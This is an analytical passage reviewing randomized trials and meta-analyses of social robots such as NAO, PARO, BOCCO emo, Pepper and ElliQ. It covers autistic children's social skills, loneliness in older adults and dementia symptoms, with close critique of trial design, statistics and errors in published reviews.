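Two studies of self-initiation, in which a child starts communicating without a prompt, gave different results. In the first, researchers measured how often children did this during a structured session with a therapist. Both therapy groups improved, with no significant difference between them. De Korte and colleagues looked at the same behaviour in videos of 44 of the children with their parents. According to a summary in Behaviorist Book Club's *Autism & Developmental*, the coders did not know which children had worked with the robot. Self-initiations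 rose in both groups, but those the researchers classed as functional improved most in the robot group.

### Robot, therapist or no treatment

*Effectiveness of robotic intervention on improving social development and participation of children* (Chung, Sin and Chow, 2024) describes a trial with an untreated group, which the DREAM trials lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 60 autistic children, 20 to a therapist assisted by NAO, 20 to a therapist alone and 20 to no treatment. *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025) adds that the children in this trial were 5 to 11 years old and that both treated groups had the same 12-week programme of games, stories, singing and dancing.

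On the ADOS, the robot group improved more in communication and social interaction than either the therapist group or the untreated group. On the parents' Social Responsiveness Scale, both treated groups did better than the untreated group, but the robot group did not do significantly better than the therapist group. Parents knew whether their child had received any treatment, which may explain some of the difference from the untreated group. The robot may also have improved children's behavior with an examiner, which the ADOS measures, more than their behavior at home, which parents see. In the Dutch trial, however, parents rated the robot group higher than the group that had therapy alone, so the two trials agree only on the ADOS.

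A Greek trial by Holeva and colleagues compared a therapist assisted by the robot NAO with a therapist alone. It enrolled 51 children aged 6 to 12, according to the trial register ISRCTN (2022), and NAO took part in 21 sessions. The researchers tested how well children recognised emotions and understood other people's thoughts, and gave questionnaires to parents and teachers. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students*, a review, reports that psychosocial skills improved in both groups and that social interaction was better in the robot group. The researchers registered the hypothesis that the groups would make "similar improvements", without stating how large a difference would still count as similar. They registered it a year after enrolling the last child.

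*Social skills training for children with autism spectrum disorder* (Yun, Choi and colleagues, 2017) describes eight sessions that taught eye contact and the recognition of facial emotions. Eight boys trained with a robot and seven with a therapist. Kouroupa and colleagues list no significant difference between the groups in eye contact, measured from video. With groups this small, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend more than one standard deviation in each direction even if the averages were identical. The trial therefore can't show whether the robot matched the therapist or did far better or far worse.

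So's research group in Hong Kong has used NAO to teach gestures, which the robot performs while telling stories. In one trial, 15 children aged four to six had four half-hour sessions. The group has also taught joint attention through short plays. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* describes a trial in which 12 children acted in plays with robots and human experimenters while 11 stayed on a waiting list. A month after training, the children who had acted initiated more joint attention, and their parents reported milder social difficulties. As in other waiting-list trials, extra attention from adults could explain the improvement.

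*Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* (Law and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial with a stronger comparison. The researchers assigned 38 children aged six to nine to watch plays with the same content, performed by either robots or people, in six half-hour sessions. They reported a significant gain in the robot group but not in the human group. This favours the robots, but a significant gain in only one group does not in itself establish that the groups differ.

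Researchers in Genoa have come closest to testing whether predictability helps. ISRCTN's *Using robots-assisted training to boost social skills in children with autism* (2025) describes a trial in which 46 children aged five to nine practised everyday scenes, such as ordering in a café, with the humanoid robot iCub. The plan included a condition in which a clinician imitates the robot's behaviour. If children learned as much from the clinician as from the robot, simple and consistent behaviour would explain the benefit, and a therapist could provide it without a machine. Each child had both robot-assisted and traditional therapy, in random order, and the assessors did not know which came first. The break between them was only one to two weeks, which is too short for children to unlearn a social skill, so scores after the second treatment partly reflect the first.

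Most of these trials leave out autistic children with an intellectual disability. The Dutch and Greek trials, and the one by Chung and colleagues, all required an IQ of about 70 or more. Kouroupa and colleagues list an exception, a Hong Kong study of 18 children with IQs below 70, whose joint attention improved after six half-hour sessions at school. Very young children may respond differently from older ones. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* describes a trial by Zheng and colleagues in which toddlers aged one to three played joint attention games with NAO. Some improved and others got worse, and the review concludes that such robots may not suit every young autistic child.

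### Whose goals does the therapy serve?

Many autistic self-advocates, and some researchers, object to what these therapies try to teach. Eye contact is the usual example. Many autistic people find it uncomfortable or say it makes listening harder, so a child who learns to make eye contact may look more attentive while following less of the conversation. Groups such as the Autistic Self Advocacy Network oppose therapies that train children to appear less autistic, arguing that hiding their traits is tiring and can harm their mental health. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and called this the "double empathy problem". If he is right, training only the autistic child treats a shared difficulty as the child's fault.

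The objection applies to how researchers measure success as well as what they teach. Yun and colleagues made eye contact a target, and David and colleagues used it as a sign of engagement, so a child who listened while looking away would have seemed less engaged. The total score on the Social Responsiveness Scale includes restricted interests and repetitive behaviour, so a child who stopped flapping their hands could count as improved even if the flapping had been harmless or calming.

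Defenders of the therapies reply that therapists can choose goals with the child and family. In the Dutch trial, therapists adjusted the targets to each child and built the exercises around the child's choices. Possible targets included asking for help and protesting, which both give a child more say over what other people do. Byford reports in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that David and colleagues consulted parents, teachers and children when designing their trials. Joint attention is also easier to defend as a goal than eye contact. In the DREAM exercise, the child has to look where the robot is looking but does not have to meet its gaze.

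This answers the objection only in part. A four-year-old cannot weigh the purposes of a therapy, so adults make most of the choices, and some parents may want their child to seem less autistic. Individual goals also make trials harder to run, because researchers need a common measure. They could rate each child's progress towards that child's own goals and ask the children how they feel. In the trial by Holeva and colleagues, children used a row of faces to rate statements such as "I feel better since I've been coming here", and completed a sentence about what they had disliked most. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues suggest that future studies let children and parents choose between therapy with and without the robot, and record their reasons.

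## Trials against loneliness in older adults

Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers have to ask people about it instead of filming their behaviour or relying on a carer's ratings. People with advanced dementia often cannot answer these questions, and few of the trials include them.

### How researchers measure loneliness

*Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* (Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues, 2026) describes loneliness as a distressing gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. Social isolation is an objective lack of contact with other people. A widow may see her children every day and still feel lonely, while someone with few visitors may be content.

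The usual measure is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which 55 of the 79 studies in Bergsträsser and colleagues' review used. The full version has 20 questions about how often a person has certain feelings. According to PlainTrial, a website that summarises trial registrations, 11 questions concern loneliness and nine concern connection with others. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, and researchers reverse the scores for the nine questions about connection before adding up all 20. Totals run from 20 to 80, and higher totals mean more loneliness.

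Bergsträsser and colleagues rated all 24 randomized trials in their review at high risk of bias, mainly because participants rated their own loneliness and knew which treatment they received. The review covered many kinds of help besides robots.

### A trial with people living alone near Tokyo

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 people aged 65 or over who lived alone and scored at least 6 out of 12 on a three-question version of the loneliness scale. Their average age was 82, and nearly all were women. They were lonely but generally not isolated, meeting or speaking to friends, neighbours or relatives about 37 times a month on average.

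The researchers randomly assigned 36 people to have BOCCO emo, the small tabletop robot, at home for four weeks. The other 37 had no service during that time but could use the robot afterwards. Sixty-eight people, 34 in each group, completed the 20-question scale before and after the four weeks.

Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the waiting group, a difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Moving one step on three of the 20 questions changes a person's score by three points. The effect was small relative to the spread of scores at the start (effect size about 0.28). Psychological well-being, scored from 0 to 25, also improved by 1.9 points more in the robot group. Depression, self-rated health and how often people laughed did not differ significantly between the groups.

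Murayama and Takase designed the trial to detect a difference of 7 points, and the confidence interval rules out an effect that large. They could still detect a smaller effect because they compared people with their own earlier scores. They took the 7-point target from an earlier trial of PARO in a care home, not from evidence about how much improvement people notice. Murayama and Takase suggest that their effect was smaller because Japanese people tend to play down negative emotions, or because care homes offer more social contact for a robot to build on. The earlier trial may also have overestimated the benefit, as small trials with significant results often do.

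The robot made no measurable difference to how often people had contact with others. The two groups' changes differed by 0.1 contacts a month (interval −7.6 to 7.8), so the trial could have missed a rise or fall in contact of about a fifth. A few participants said they had talked to friends about the robot or enjoyed exchanging messages with their family through it. Murayama and Takase interpret these comments as a sign of more frequent social interaction, but their figures do not support this. Participants could still have become less lonely, because they felt better about their existing relationships or because the robot service was company in itself.

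### The people behind the robot

People provided much of the company that participants got from BOCCO emo. When a participant spoke to the robot, it sent the recording to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for it to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock. Software handled the morning and evening greetings, quizzes and reminders to take medicine. Relatives could also send messages from their phones. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day.

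Participants commented that replies from people felt more authentic than replies from artificial intelligence, so at least some of them knew that a person was behind the robot, unlike the users in a typical Wizard-of-Oz study. This also affects what the loneliness scale measured, because one item on it is how often people feel that there is someone they can talk to. With an operator on call all night, a participant could truthfully give a better answer than before.

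The trial therefore compared a staffed messaging service, delivered through a robot, with no service at all. It cannot show whether the robot mattered, or whether the same operators could have done as much good by telephone. Murayama and Takase expect the findings to apply to other social robots because users of fully automated ones have described similar experiences. But similar comments do not establish a similar effect on loneliness, and the researchers also suggest that the human replies may have helped. Separating the effects of the robot and the operators would require giving some participants the same robot with automatic replies and others the same operators without the robot.

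### Who became less lonely

*Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) is a later analysis of which participants improved most. It combines the 34 people who used the robot first with 33 from the waiting group who used it afterwards. Loneliness fell by 2.6 points on average, but individual results ranged from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 13.

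Loneliness fell more among participants who had less contact with others beforehand. The researchers grouped participants by whether they had contact at least four times a week, one to three times a week, or less than once a week, and each step down was associated with an additional 2.1-point drop in loneliness. This is plausible, since a talking robot may mean more to someone who rarely talks to anyone. But the analysis had no comparison group, so it cannot show that isolated people benefited more from the robot. It also tested ten characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons, and Murayama and Takase describe the result as a hypothesis for future trials.

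People who were lonelier at the start also improved more, but this is even weaker evidence, because someone who scores unusually high for loneliness one day tends to score closer to their own average the next time, with or without a robot.

The waiting group's results are hard to reconcile with the original trial. If loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the first group and 2.6 points overall, it must have fallen by only about 1.5 points in the waiting group after they received the robot. Their loneliness had already fallen by 0.6 points while they waited. Yet the later analysis reports that, after adjustment for other characteristics, the waiting group improved about 3 points more than the first group. Adjustment would not normally reverse a difference between randomized groups this sharply, so one of the figures may be wrong. If the 1.5-point fall is correct, the waiting group's result gives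 little support to the first group's.

### Robots in care homes

Banks and colleagues compared AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, with a living dog called Sparky. *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing*, a review, reports that the trial included 42 nursing home residents, with weekly half-hour visits over eight weeks. According to Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008), residents visited by either dog felt less lonely than those who had no visits, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two dogs.

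With about 14 people in each group, the study by Banks and colleagues was far too small to show that the robot was as good as the living dog. The residents without a dog also had no weekly visit, so the visit could explain the improvement. Murayama and Takase call the study a randomized trial, but the review classifies it as non-randomized.

Murayama and Takase took their 7-point target from a trial by Robinson and colleagues, *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (2013). In that trial, 40 residents of a care facility in Auckland either joined hour-long PARO sessions twice a week for 12 weeks or attended the facility's normal activities. Loneliness fell significantly more in the PARO group. This was a better comparison than the one near Tokyo because residents without the robot also had something to do.

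PARO, the robotic seal, may have reduced loneliness by giving residents something to talk about. The sessions took place in groups, and more residents joined in conversation about PARO than about the dog that lived in the home. If conversation explains the effect, a resident who used PARO alone might not become less lonely. The trial also measured depression and quality of life. What appears to be its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry, ANZCTR's *Can the companion robot Paro improve quality of life*, dates from after the study had begun, so there is no firm evidence that the researchers chose loneliness as a main outcome in advance.

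*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested a robot that could hold a conversation without a human operator. The researchers placed the robot, a humanoid called Pepper, in residents' rooms for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. Residents could chat with it, play games, listen to music or call relatives. One version chose greetings and topics based on the resident's culture (English, Indian or Japanese). A second version started with more general assumptions, so it might ask an English resident about sumo wrestling. Both adjusted to what the resident said they liked. A third group of residents received usual care.

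The table shows average scores before and after the two weeks for the 33 residents who completed the trial. They answered an eight-question version of the UCLA scale, on which higher scores mean more loneliness. Higher emotional well-being scores are better.

| Group | Residents | Loneliness (8 to 32) | Emotional well-being (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper adapted to culture | 12 | 14.9 to 14.3 | 83.0 to 89.3 |
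| Pepper with general settings | 11 | 18.8 to 17.2 | 74.2 to 74.9 |
| Usual care | 10 | 15.7 to 16.5 | 82.8 to 67.6 |

The changes in loneliness were not significant, and loneliness fell slightly more with the general version of Pepper than with the culturally adapted one. Emotional well-being was significantly better with the adapted robot than with usual care, but about 70% of that difference came from a 15-point decline in the usual-care group. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some residents may have been disappointed to see others receive a robot. They also compared a dozen outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the well-being result could be due to chance.

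The trials differ too much to show that BOCCO emo succeeded where Pepper failed because it had human operators. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied fewer people for half as long, and their trial of 33 residents could easily have missed an effect as small as the one found near Tokyo.

### Hyodol and ElliQ

Public programmes have distributed some companion robots widely without strong trial evidence. Hyodol is a South Korean doll that looks and talks like a grandchild, reminds its user to eat and take medicine, and shares information with relatives and welfare centres. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* describes Hyodol as widely adopted and reports that the South Korean government subsidises such technology in public care.

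Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, followed 278 users in rural and medically underserved areas for about six months. Most lived alone. Average loneliness fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on a 20-to-80 scale, but the study had no control group, and participants also had home care visits and video interviews about their mental health. They completed the first questionnaire in winter and the second between July and November, so the season may have affected their mood. Among 14 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither loneliness nor depression changed significantly.

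Depressive symptoms declined more in users who started more conversations with the robot Hyodol. It may have helped them, but people whose mood is improving may also become more talkative. Jung and colleagues call their findings preliminary and recommend randomized trials.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes another Hyodol study, which grouped users by how they engaged with the robot. Loneliness fell in some groups, but not significantly. The review also describes a two-month controlled study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, social isolation and depression improved more in the robot group. This result is more favourable than the one near Tokyo, where contact with other people did not change, but Zhang and Qin did not assess the quality of the studies they reviewed.

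ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop robot with a screen and a moving, lamp-like head. It starts conversations several times a day and suggests games, exercises or calls to relatives. Most of the published figures on loneliness come from the company or its customers. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had used the robot for at least 30 days. The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, is a co-author. Of the 278 users approached, 173 replied, and 80% of those agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them.

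Respondents had used ElliQ on more days than non-respondents. If no non-respondents felt less lonely, the share across both groups would be about 50%. The robot also presented the survey, and users who regard it as a friend might hesitate to rate it poorly. The survey recorded people's own judgment of the robot's effect, not their loneliness before and after, so its result cannot be compared with a change on the UCLA scale.

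The company's ElliQ blog gives a higher figure, 95.9%, for what appears to be the same survey. Broadbent and colleagues also cite a "95% reduction in loneliness" that New York State's Office for the Aging reported among 107 users. The magazine article *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026) repeats the figure as though loneliness itself had fallen by 95%. More likely, 95% of the users surveyed said they felt less lonely. In the robot group near Tokyo, the average loneliness score fell by 9%.

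Researchers have tested ElliQ in at least one randomized trial. *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, a registry entry from the Canadian care organisation Baycrest, describes a trial in which people aged 70 or over living alone either received ElliQ for eight weeks or joined a waiting list. The main outcome was loneliness, measured on the UCLA scale. The researchers planned to recruit 100 people and enrolled 54. The registry lists the trial as completed, but they do not appear to have published the results. Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step for ElliQ would be a randomized trial in which half the participants had "something else".

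Such a trial should also record annoyance. Some ElliQ users disliked the robot's unprompted conversation, and *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found this kind of behaviour intrusive or patronising.

### The people these trials leave out

The people in the trial near Tokyo were very old, lived alone and felt lonely, so many would call them vulnerable. They were not cognitively vulnerable, however, because the trial excluded anyone with a cognitive or physical impairment. Murayama and Takase screened people by checking their eligibility for public long-term care and sending staff without medical training to visit them at home. They report that no participant had been certified as needing care. But in a later analysis they estimate how certified participants responded, so it is unclear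 how strictly they applied the rule.

Other researchers made similar choices. Papadopoulos and colleagues screened residents for cognitive ability and turned away others at recruitment, mainly because they appeared to have memory problems. Banks and colleagues studied residents without dementia, according to *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* found only one study of low-cost robot pets that measured loneliness with a scale, and its participants were cognitively healthy. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some trials even excluded people with severe loneliness.

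There are practical reasons to exclude people with dementia from these trials. Participants have to operate the device, understand what they are consenting to and answer questions about their feelings over recent weeks. But someone with dementia may forget that the robot spoke to them an hour ago, or believe that a grandchild is in the room, and either could change whether the robot's company helps or upsets them. A benefit among people with intact memory is therefore weak evidence of a benefit for people with dementia.

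A few studies have included people with some cognitive impairment. Robinson and colleagues' PARO trial included residents with and without dementia, but with 20 people in each arm it was too small to show whether those with dementia became less lonely. The unpublished ElliQ trial excluded only people who scored below 18 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test, which would have allowed some with mild dementia to take part. Zhang and Qin describe a study of a companion robot based on a large language model that included eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. These patients and older adults in London saw potential for companionship but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy and the robot replacing human contact. The study did not test whether the robot made them less lonely.

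## What the trials show when pooled

Most of the trials described so far were too small to settle much alone. A meta-analysis combines them into a weighted average, so that chance differences partly cancel out. Researchers convert each trial's result to an effect size and give precise trials more weight. In a random-effects analysis, each trial's weight is

1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the trial's own sampling variance, which falls as the trial gets larger, and τ² is the variance of the true effect from one trial to another. This method allows for the possibility that robots work better in some places than in others. A fixed-effect analysis sets τ² to zero, which assumes that they work equally well everywhere.

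The broadest meta-analysis of these robots is by Kim and Jeon, who searched for trials up to April 2026. It includes 34 reports of randomized trials, covering 2,476 people in 17 countries. Fourteen reports concern older adults with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and nine concern autistic children. Most of the others concern children in hospital or adults recovering from a stroke. Twenty reports contributed data to at least one pooled average. None dates from after 2024, so the DREAM trials with autistic children and the loneliness trial near Tokyo are missing. The meta-analysis did not include loneliness as an outcome.

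In the table, positive figures favour the robots.

| Outcome | Trials (people) | Hedges g (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 (650) | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 | Low |
| Agitation | 4 (484) | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 | Very low |
| Depression | 7 (620) | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 | Very low |
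| Quality of life | 5 (472) | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 | Very low |
| Cognitive function | 4 (461) | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) | −1.11 to 1.47 | Very low |
| Social and communication skills | 5 (151) | 0.45 (−0.52 to 1.42) | −1.66 to 2.56 | Very low |
| Stress and pain | 6 (504) | 0.53 (−0.48 to 1.53) | −1.57 to 2.62 | Very low |

On average, the robot groups did better on every outcome, but only the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms is statistically significant. Neuropsychiatric symptoms are the behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia, such as apathy, anxiety and delusions. An effect size of 0.44 means that the average person with a robot did better than about 67% of the control group.

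Some of the other averages mix people who have little in common. The average for stress and pain combines children having a drip inserted, healthy children in a stressful social situation, autistic children and older adults. One of these trials found a very large fall in a stress hormone (g = 2.36), while another found that children's mood worsened more with the robot (g = −0.52). The average for cognition includes a trial with stroke patients who had lost awareness of one side of space. Their large improvement (g = 1.13) has little bearing on memory in dementia.

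### What a new care home could expect

The confidence interval for neuropsychiatric symptoms describes the average effect across settings. The standard error of that average is 0.158. Six trials give five degrees of freedom, for which the multiplier is 2.571, so the interval is about 0.44 ± 0.41.

The manager of a home that was in none of the trials needs to know what would happen there. A prediction interval answers that question by adding the variation between settings to the uncertainty about the average:

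g ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

Kim and Jeon estimated τ² at 0.088, which gives

0.44 ± 2.571 × √(0.158² + 0.088) = 0.44 ± 2.571 × 0.336 = 0.44 ± 0.86

or −0.42 to 1.30. The true effect in the new home could be very large, absent or moderately harmful. These possibilities are not equally likely. On the assumptions behind the formula, there is about one chance in eight that the robots would bring no benefit or make symptoms worse, and one in four that the effect would be below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. A benefit is still the best guess.

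More trials would shrink the standard error but not the differences between settings, so they would not necessarily solve the manager's problem. If the average and τ² stayed the same, even an unlimited number of trials would leave a prediction interval of −0.14 to 1.02. To narrow it further, researchers would have to find out why the results differ.

Some of the spread probably arises because the trials used different robots, scales and control groups. Six trials also give only a rough estimate of τ². The interval is therefore only approximate, but it is a reason not to assume a benefit, and a home that tries a robot should track its own residents' symptoms.

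### How firm is the one significant result?

Kim and Jeon rated certainty with GRADE, a system widely used for medical guidelines. Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high", and reviewers lower the rating one level for each serious problem and two for each very serious one. They check for bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (from people or measures that don't match the question), imprecision and signs of unpublished studies.

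Kim and Jeon rated the evidence on neuropsychiatric symptoms "low" after deducting one level for bias and one for inconsistency. Of the 34 reports, 30 raised some concerns about bias and the other four had a high risk of it. Kim and Jeon did not deduct a level for imprecision, although the confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a large one, so a stricter panel could have rated this evidence "very low" too. They did deduct a level from agitation for inconsistency, even though its trials agreed with each other better than those for any other outcome. Without that deduction, agitation would also have rated "low".

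They then repeated the analysis of neuropsychiatric symptoms six times, leaving out a different trial each time, and the result lost significance in five of the six. This is less serious than it sounds, because dropping any trial widens the interval, and a result that only just reaches significance (p = 0.04) will often lose it. Without the American PARO trial by Petersen and colleagues, for example, the average fell only from 0.44 to 0.40, but the interval widened to −0.11 to 0.91.

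That trial has a more serious problem. Its table shows positive changes in anxiety and depression scores, and its abstract says the scores increased in the PARO group, yet its conclusion reports less anxiety. Kim and Jeon assumed that the positive figures meant improvement. If they were wrong, they counted the trial in the robots' favour when it should count against the robots.

The result stayed significant only without the Spanish trial by Valentí Soler and colleagues, and leaving it out raised the average to 0.54. That trial's control group had the same therapist and activities, so we would expect a weaker result if staff attention explains part of the benefit in the other trials, though a single trial cannot establish this.

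The largest effect in the group (g = 1.05) came from the Cornish trial of robot cats and dogs, where staff ratings and deaths among residents may have exaggerated the benefit. Kim and Jeon give it a confidence interval of 0.52 to 1.59, which is the interval expected from 63 independent participants. They therefore appear not to have adjusted for residents sharing eight homes, which would have given this trial too much weight.

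### Overlap and errors in the review

The results for neuropsychiatric symptoms and agitation rest largely on the same data. All four trials in the agitation average are among the six in the neuropsychiatric average. Three of them contribute the same scale to both averages, an agitation scale in the Norwegian and Australian trials and an anxiety scale in Petersen and colleagues' trial. The Spanish trial contributes its total symptom score to the neuropsychiatric average and the agitation part of that score to the agitation average. The neuropsychiatric result, the only significant one, is therefore largely about agitation.

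One of those two is a Hong Kong trial by Chen and colleagues of Kabochan, a small humanoid companion robot. Kim and Jeon mistakenly attribute to it a difference of −1.89 points on an agitation questionnaire, which comes from the Australian PARO trial. They attribute the figure correctly elsewhere in the paper. They also mistakenly attribute to the Spanish trial the delayed fall in agitation that Jøranson and colleagues found in Norway.

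These may be slips in the text that did not affect the calculations. Another inconsistency is harder to dismiss. The review gives two different lists of the four studies with a high risk of bias, and reports that removing those four changed the averages by no more than 0.06. But only one study on the first list, the Spanish trial, contributed to any average, and removing it alone changed the neuropsychiatric result by 0.10. Kim and Jeon also estimated about a quarter of the pooled results from text or graphs, and did not publicly register their plan in advance.

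The review aimed to determine whether results depend more on the type of robot or on the people using it. The trials could not separate the two because the type of robot changed along with the users. All four trials in the agitation average used PARO, and all five in the social skills average used humanoids with autistic children.

Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not support routine use. They suggest further trials of PARO sessions, led by trained staff and held two or three times a week for at least ten weeks. However, the trial with the largest effect, in Cornwall, had no fixed sessions.

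### Why reviews of dementia trials disagree

Other reviews reach more favourable conclusions, particularly about agitation. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021) found a significant reduction in agitation, but *Socially assistive robots for people with dementia* (Yu, Sommerlad and colleagues, 2022) did not. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan and Zhao, 2025) and *Artificial Intelligence-Based Socially Assistive Robots in Dementia Care* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, also found a significant reduction. The table reverses signs where necessary so that positive figures favour the robots.

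| Review | Trials measuring agitation | Effect on agitation (95% confidence interval) | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 3 | 0.37 (0.10 to 0.64) | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 | 0.25 (−0.06 to 0.57) | No |
| Fan and Zhao | 4 | 0.36 (0.17 to 0.56) | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Not stated | 0.26 (0.03 to 0.49) | Yes |
| Kim and Jeon | 4 | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | No |

The reviews' estimates of the effect differ much less in size than in statistical significance. All five lie between 0.25 and 0.37, a small benefit. However, they are not independent, because the reviews include many of the same trials. For instance, Lu and colleagues, Fan and Zhao, and Kim and Jeon all include the Norwegian trial in their averages.

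Differences in statistical method explain much of the disagreement about significance. With only a few trials, τ² is hard to estimate, and the traditional method tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. Kim and Jeon used the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman correction, which recalculates the standard error and uses a larger multiplier. For four trials, the multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96. With a multiplier of 1.96 and the same standard error, their interval for agitation would have been about 0.08 to 0.56, which is a significant benefit. They had used a traditional method in the first version of their paper.

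Fan and Zhao used a fixed-effect analysis whenever statistical tests showed little variation between trials, including for agitation. Those tests often miss real variation with only four trials. The resulting interval summarizes those trials fairly if the effect is the same everywhere, but it understates the uncertainty about the effect in a new care home. A test for missing studies also suggested possible publication bias for agitation, although correcting for it barely changed the estimate.

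How reviewers classify the scales also matters. Fan and Zhao found no significant effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms (0.09 in the robots' favour, interval −0.16 to 0.35), the reverse of Kim and Jeon's pattern. *Effectiveness of Robot Interventions for Cognitive and Psychological Outcomes among Older Adults* (Noh and Shim, 2023) likewise found no improvement in neuropsychiatric symptoms, though it did find improvements in agitation and anxiety. Kim and Jeon counted agitation and anxiety scales as measures of neuropsychiatric symptoms, so their one significant result may depend on that choice.

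The meaning of a pooled average depends on the comparison group. For the Australian trial, Kim and Jeon compared PARO with usual care, so their estimate of the robot's effect includes any benefit from the visit and the soft toy. On the staff questionnaire, the difference between PARO and usual care was nearly twice that between PARO and the switched-off seal, although neither difference was significant.

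Yu and colleagues analysed comparisons with usual care separately from comparisons with active controls, and reduced each cluster trial to its effective sample size. Against active controls, they found almost no average difference in neuropsychiatric symptoms (0.02), but this result came from two trials with 145 people, and the interval was far too wide to rule out a benefit. They left out the Australian trial, the best source on this question, because they could not obtain the data they needed. They concluded that there was no clear evidence of benefit.

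### Counting the same people more than once

*Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* (Nam and Park, 2024) reports a significant overall effect of 0.29 from 20 randomized trials. Its table lists 20 papers, but several describe the same participants. The Australian trial appears three times, with 278, 122 and 275 people, although it had only 415 residents in total. The Norwegian and Hong Kong trials each appear twice, and a Danish trial apparently does too. The 20 papers therefore cover about 15 separate groups of people.

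A clear strength of Kim and Jeon's review is that it counts each group of participants only once for each outcome. Double counting gives some trials too much weight and makes the average look more precise than it is.

Nam and Park also combined symptoms with engagement. Of the 174 effect sizes in their breakdown by outcome, 84 concern what they call social participation, which includes how much people engaged with the activity. Another 48 concern emotions such as pleasure and anger, and only 42 concern neuropsychiatric symptoms. Robots reliably hold people's attention, so counting engagement as a benefit makes a favourable result likely even if symptoms do not change.

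For neuropsychiatric symptoms alone, Nam and Park report an estimate of 0.26, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.32. An interval that narrow would ordinarily require comparing two groups totaling about 3,500 unrelated people, more than twice as many as the review included, even counting some people more than once. It is this narrow because this part of the analysis treats several results from one trial as if they came from different people. The estimate itself is not implausible and is close to the other reviews' figures for agitation.

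### Autistic children

Kouroupa and colleagues pooled seven trials of social skills and found a significant benefit of 0.35 (interval 0.09 to 0.61). They found no significant effect on emotional skills (0.63, from two trials) or motor skills (−0.10, from three), but the intervals were very wide. Kim and Jeon's average for social skills was higher, at 0.45, but not significant. Their five trials varied widely and included one that taught gestures, which Kouroupa and colleagues classed as a motor outcome.

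Most control groups in this analysis worked with a human therapist, and an advantage of 0.35 over a therapist would be more impressive than the same advantage over usual care. But most assessors knew which children had the robot, often because it was visible in the videos they scored. The result may partly reflect what assessors expected, or how children behaved while the robot was present.

The findings about who benefits, and where, need similar caution. Across all 12 trials in the analysis, robots had a larger effect on younger children. The reported p-value of 0.02 appears to be one-sided, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.05. Robots also had a significant effect in clinics (0.57) but not in homes (0.16) or schools (−0.16). Only two trials took place in homes and four in schools, and the intervals overlap. The skills taught also differed. At least one of the school trials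 taught gestures, and motor skills had the poorest results overall.

### Loneliness

Reviews of loneliness in older adults report some of the largest average effects, but many of the studies behind them had no control group. *Wired for companionship* (2025) combines 19 studies, only eight of which had a control group, and finds a reduction in loneliness of 0.59 standard deviations (interval 0.26 to 0.92). Applying the prediction formula to its figures gives a range from an increase of about 0.5 to a reduction of about 1.7. The eight controlled studies gave a larger estimate, 0.88, but their results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

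*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (2026) includes only randomized trials. Its three loneliness trials, with a total of 190 people, show a similar average reduction of 0.67, but the interval runs from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23. The effect in the trial near Tokyo was less than half that average.

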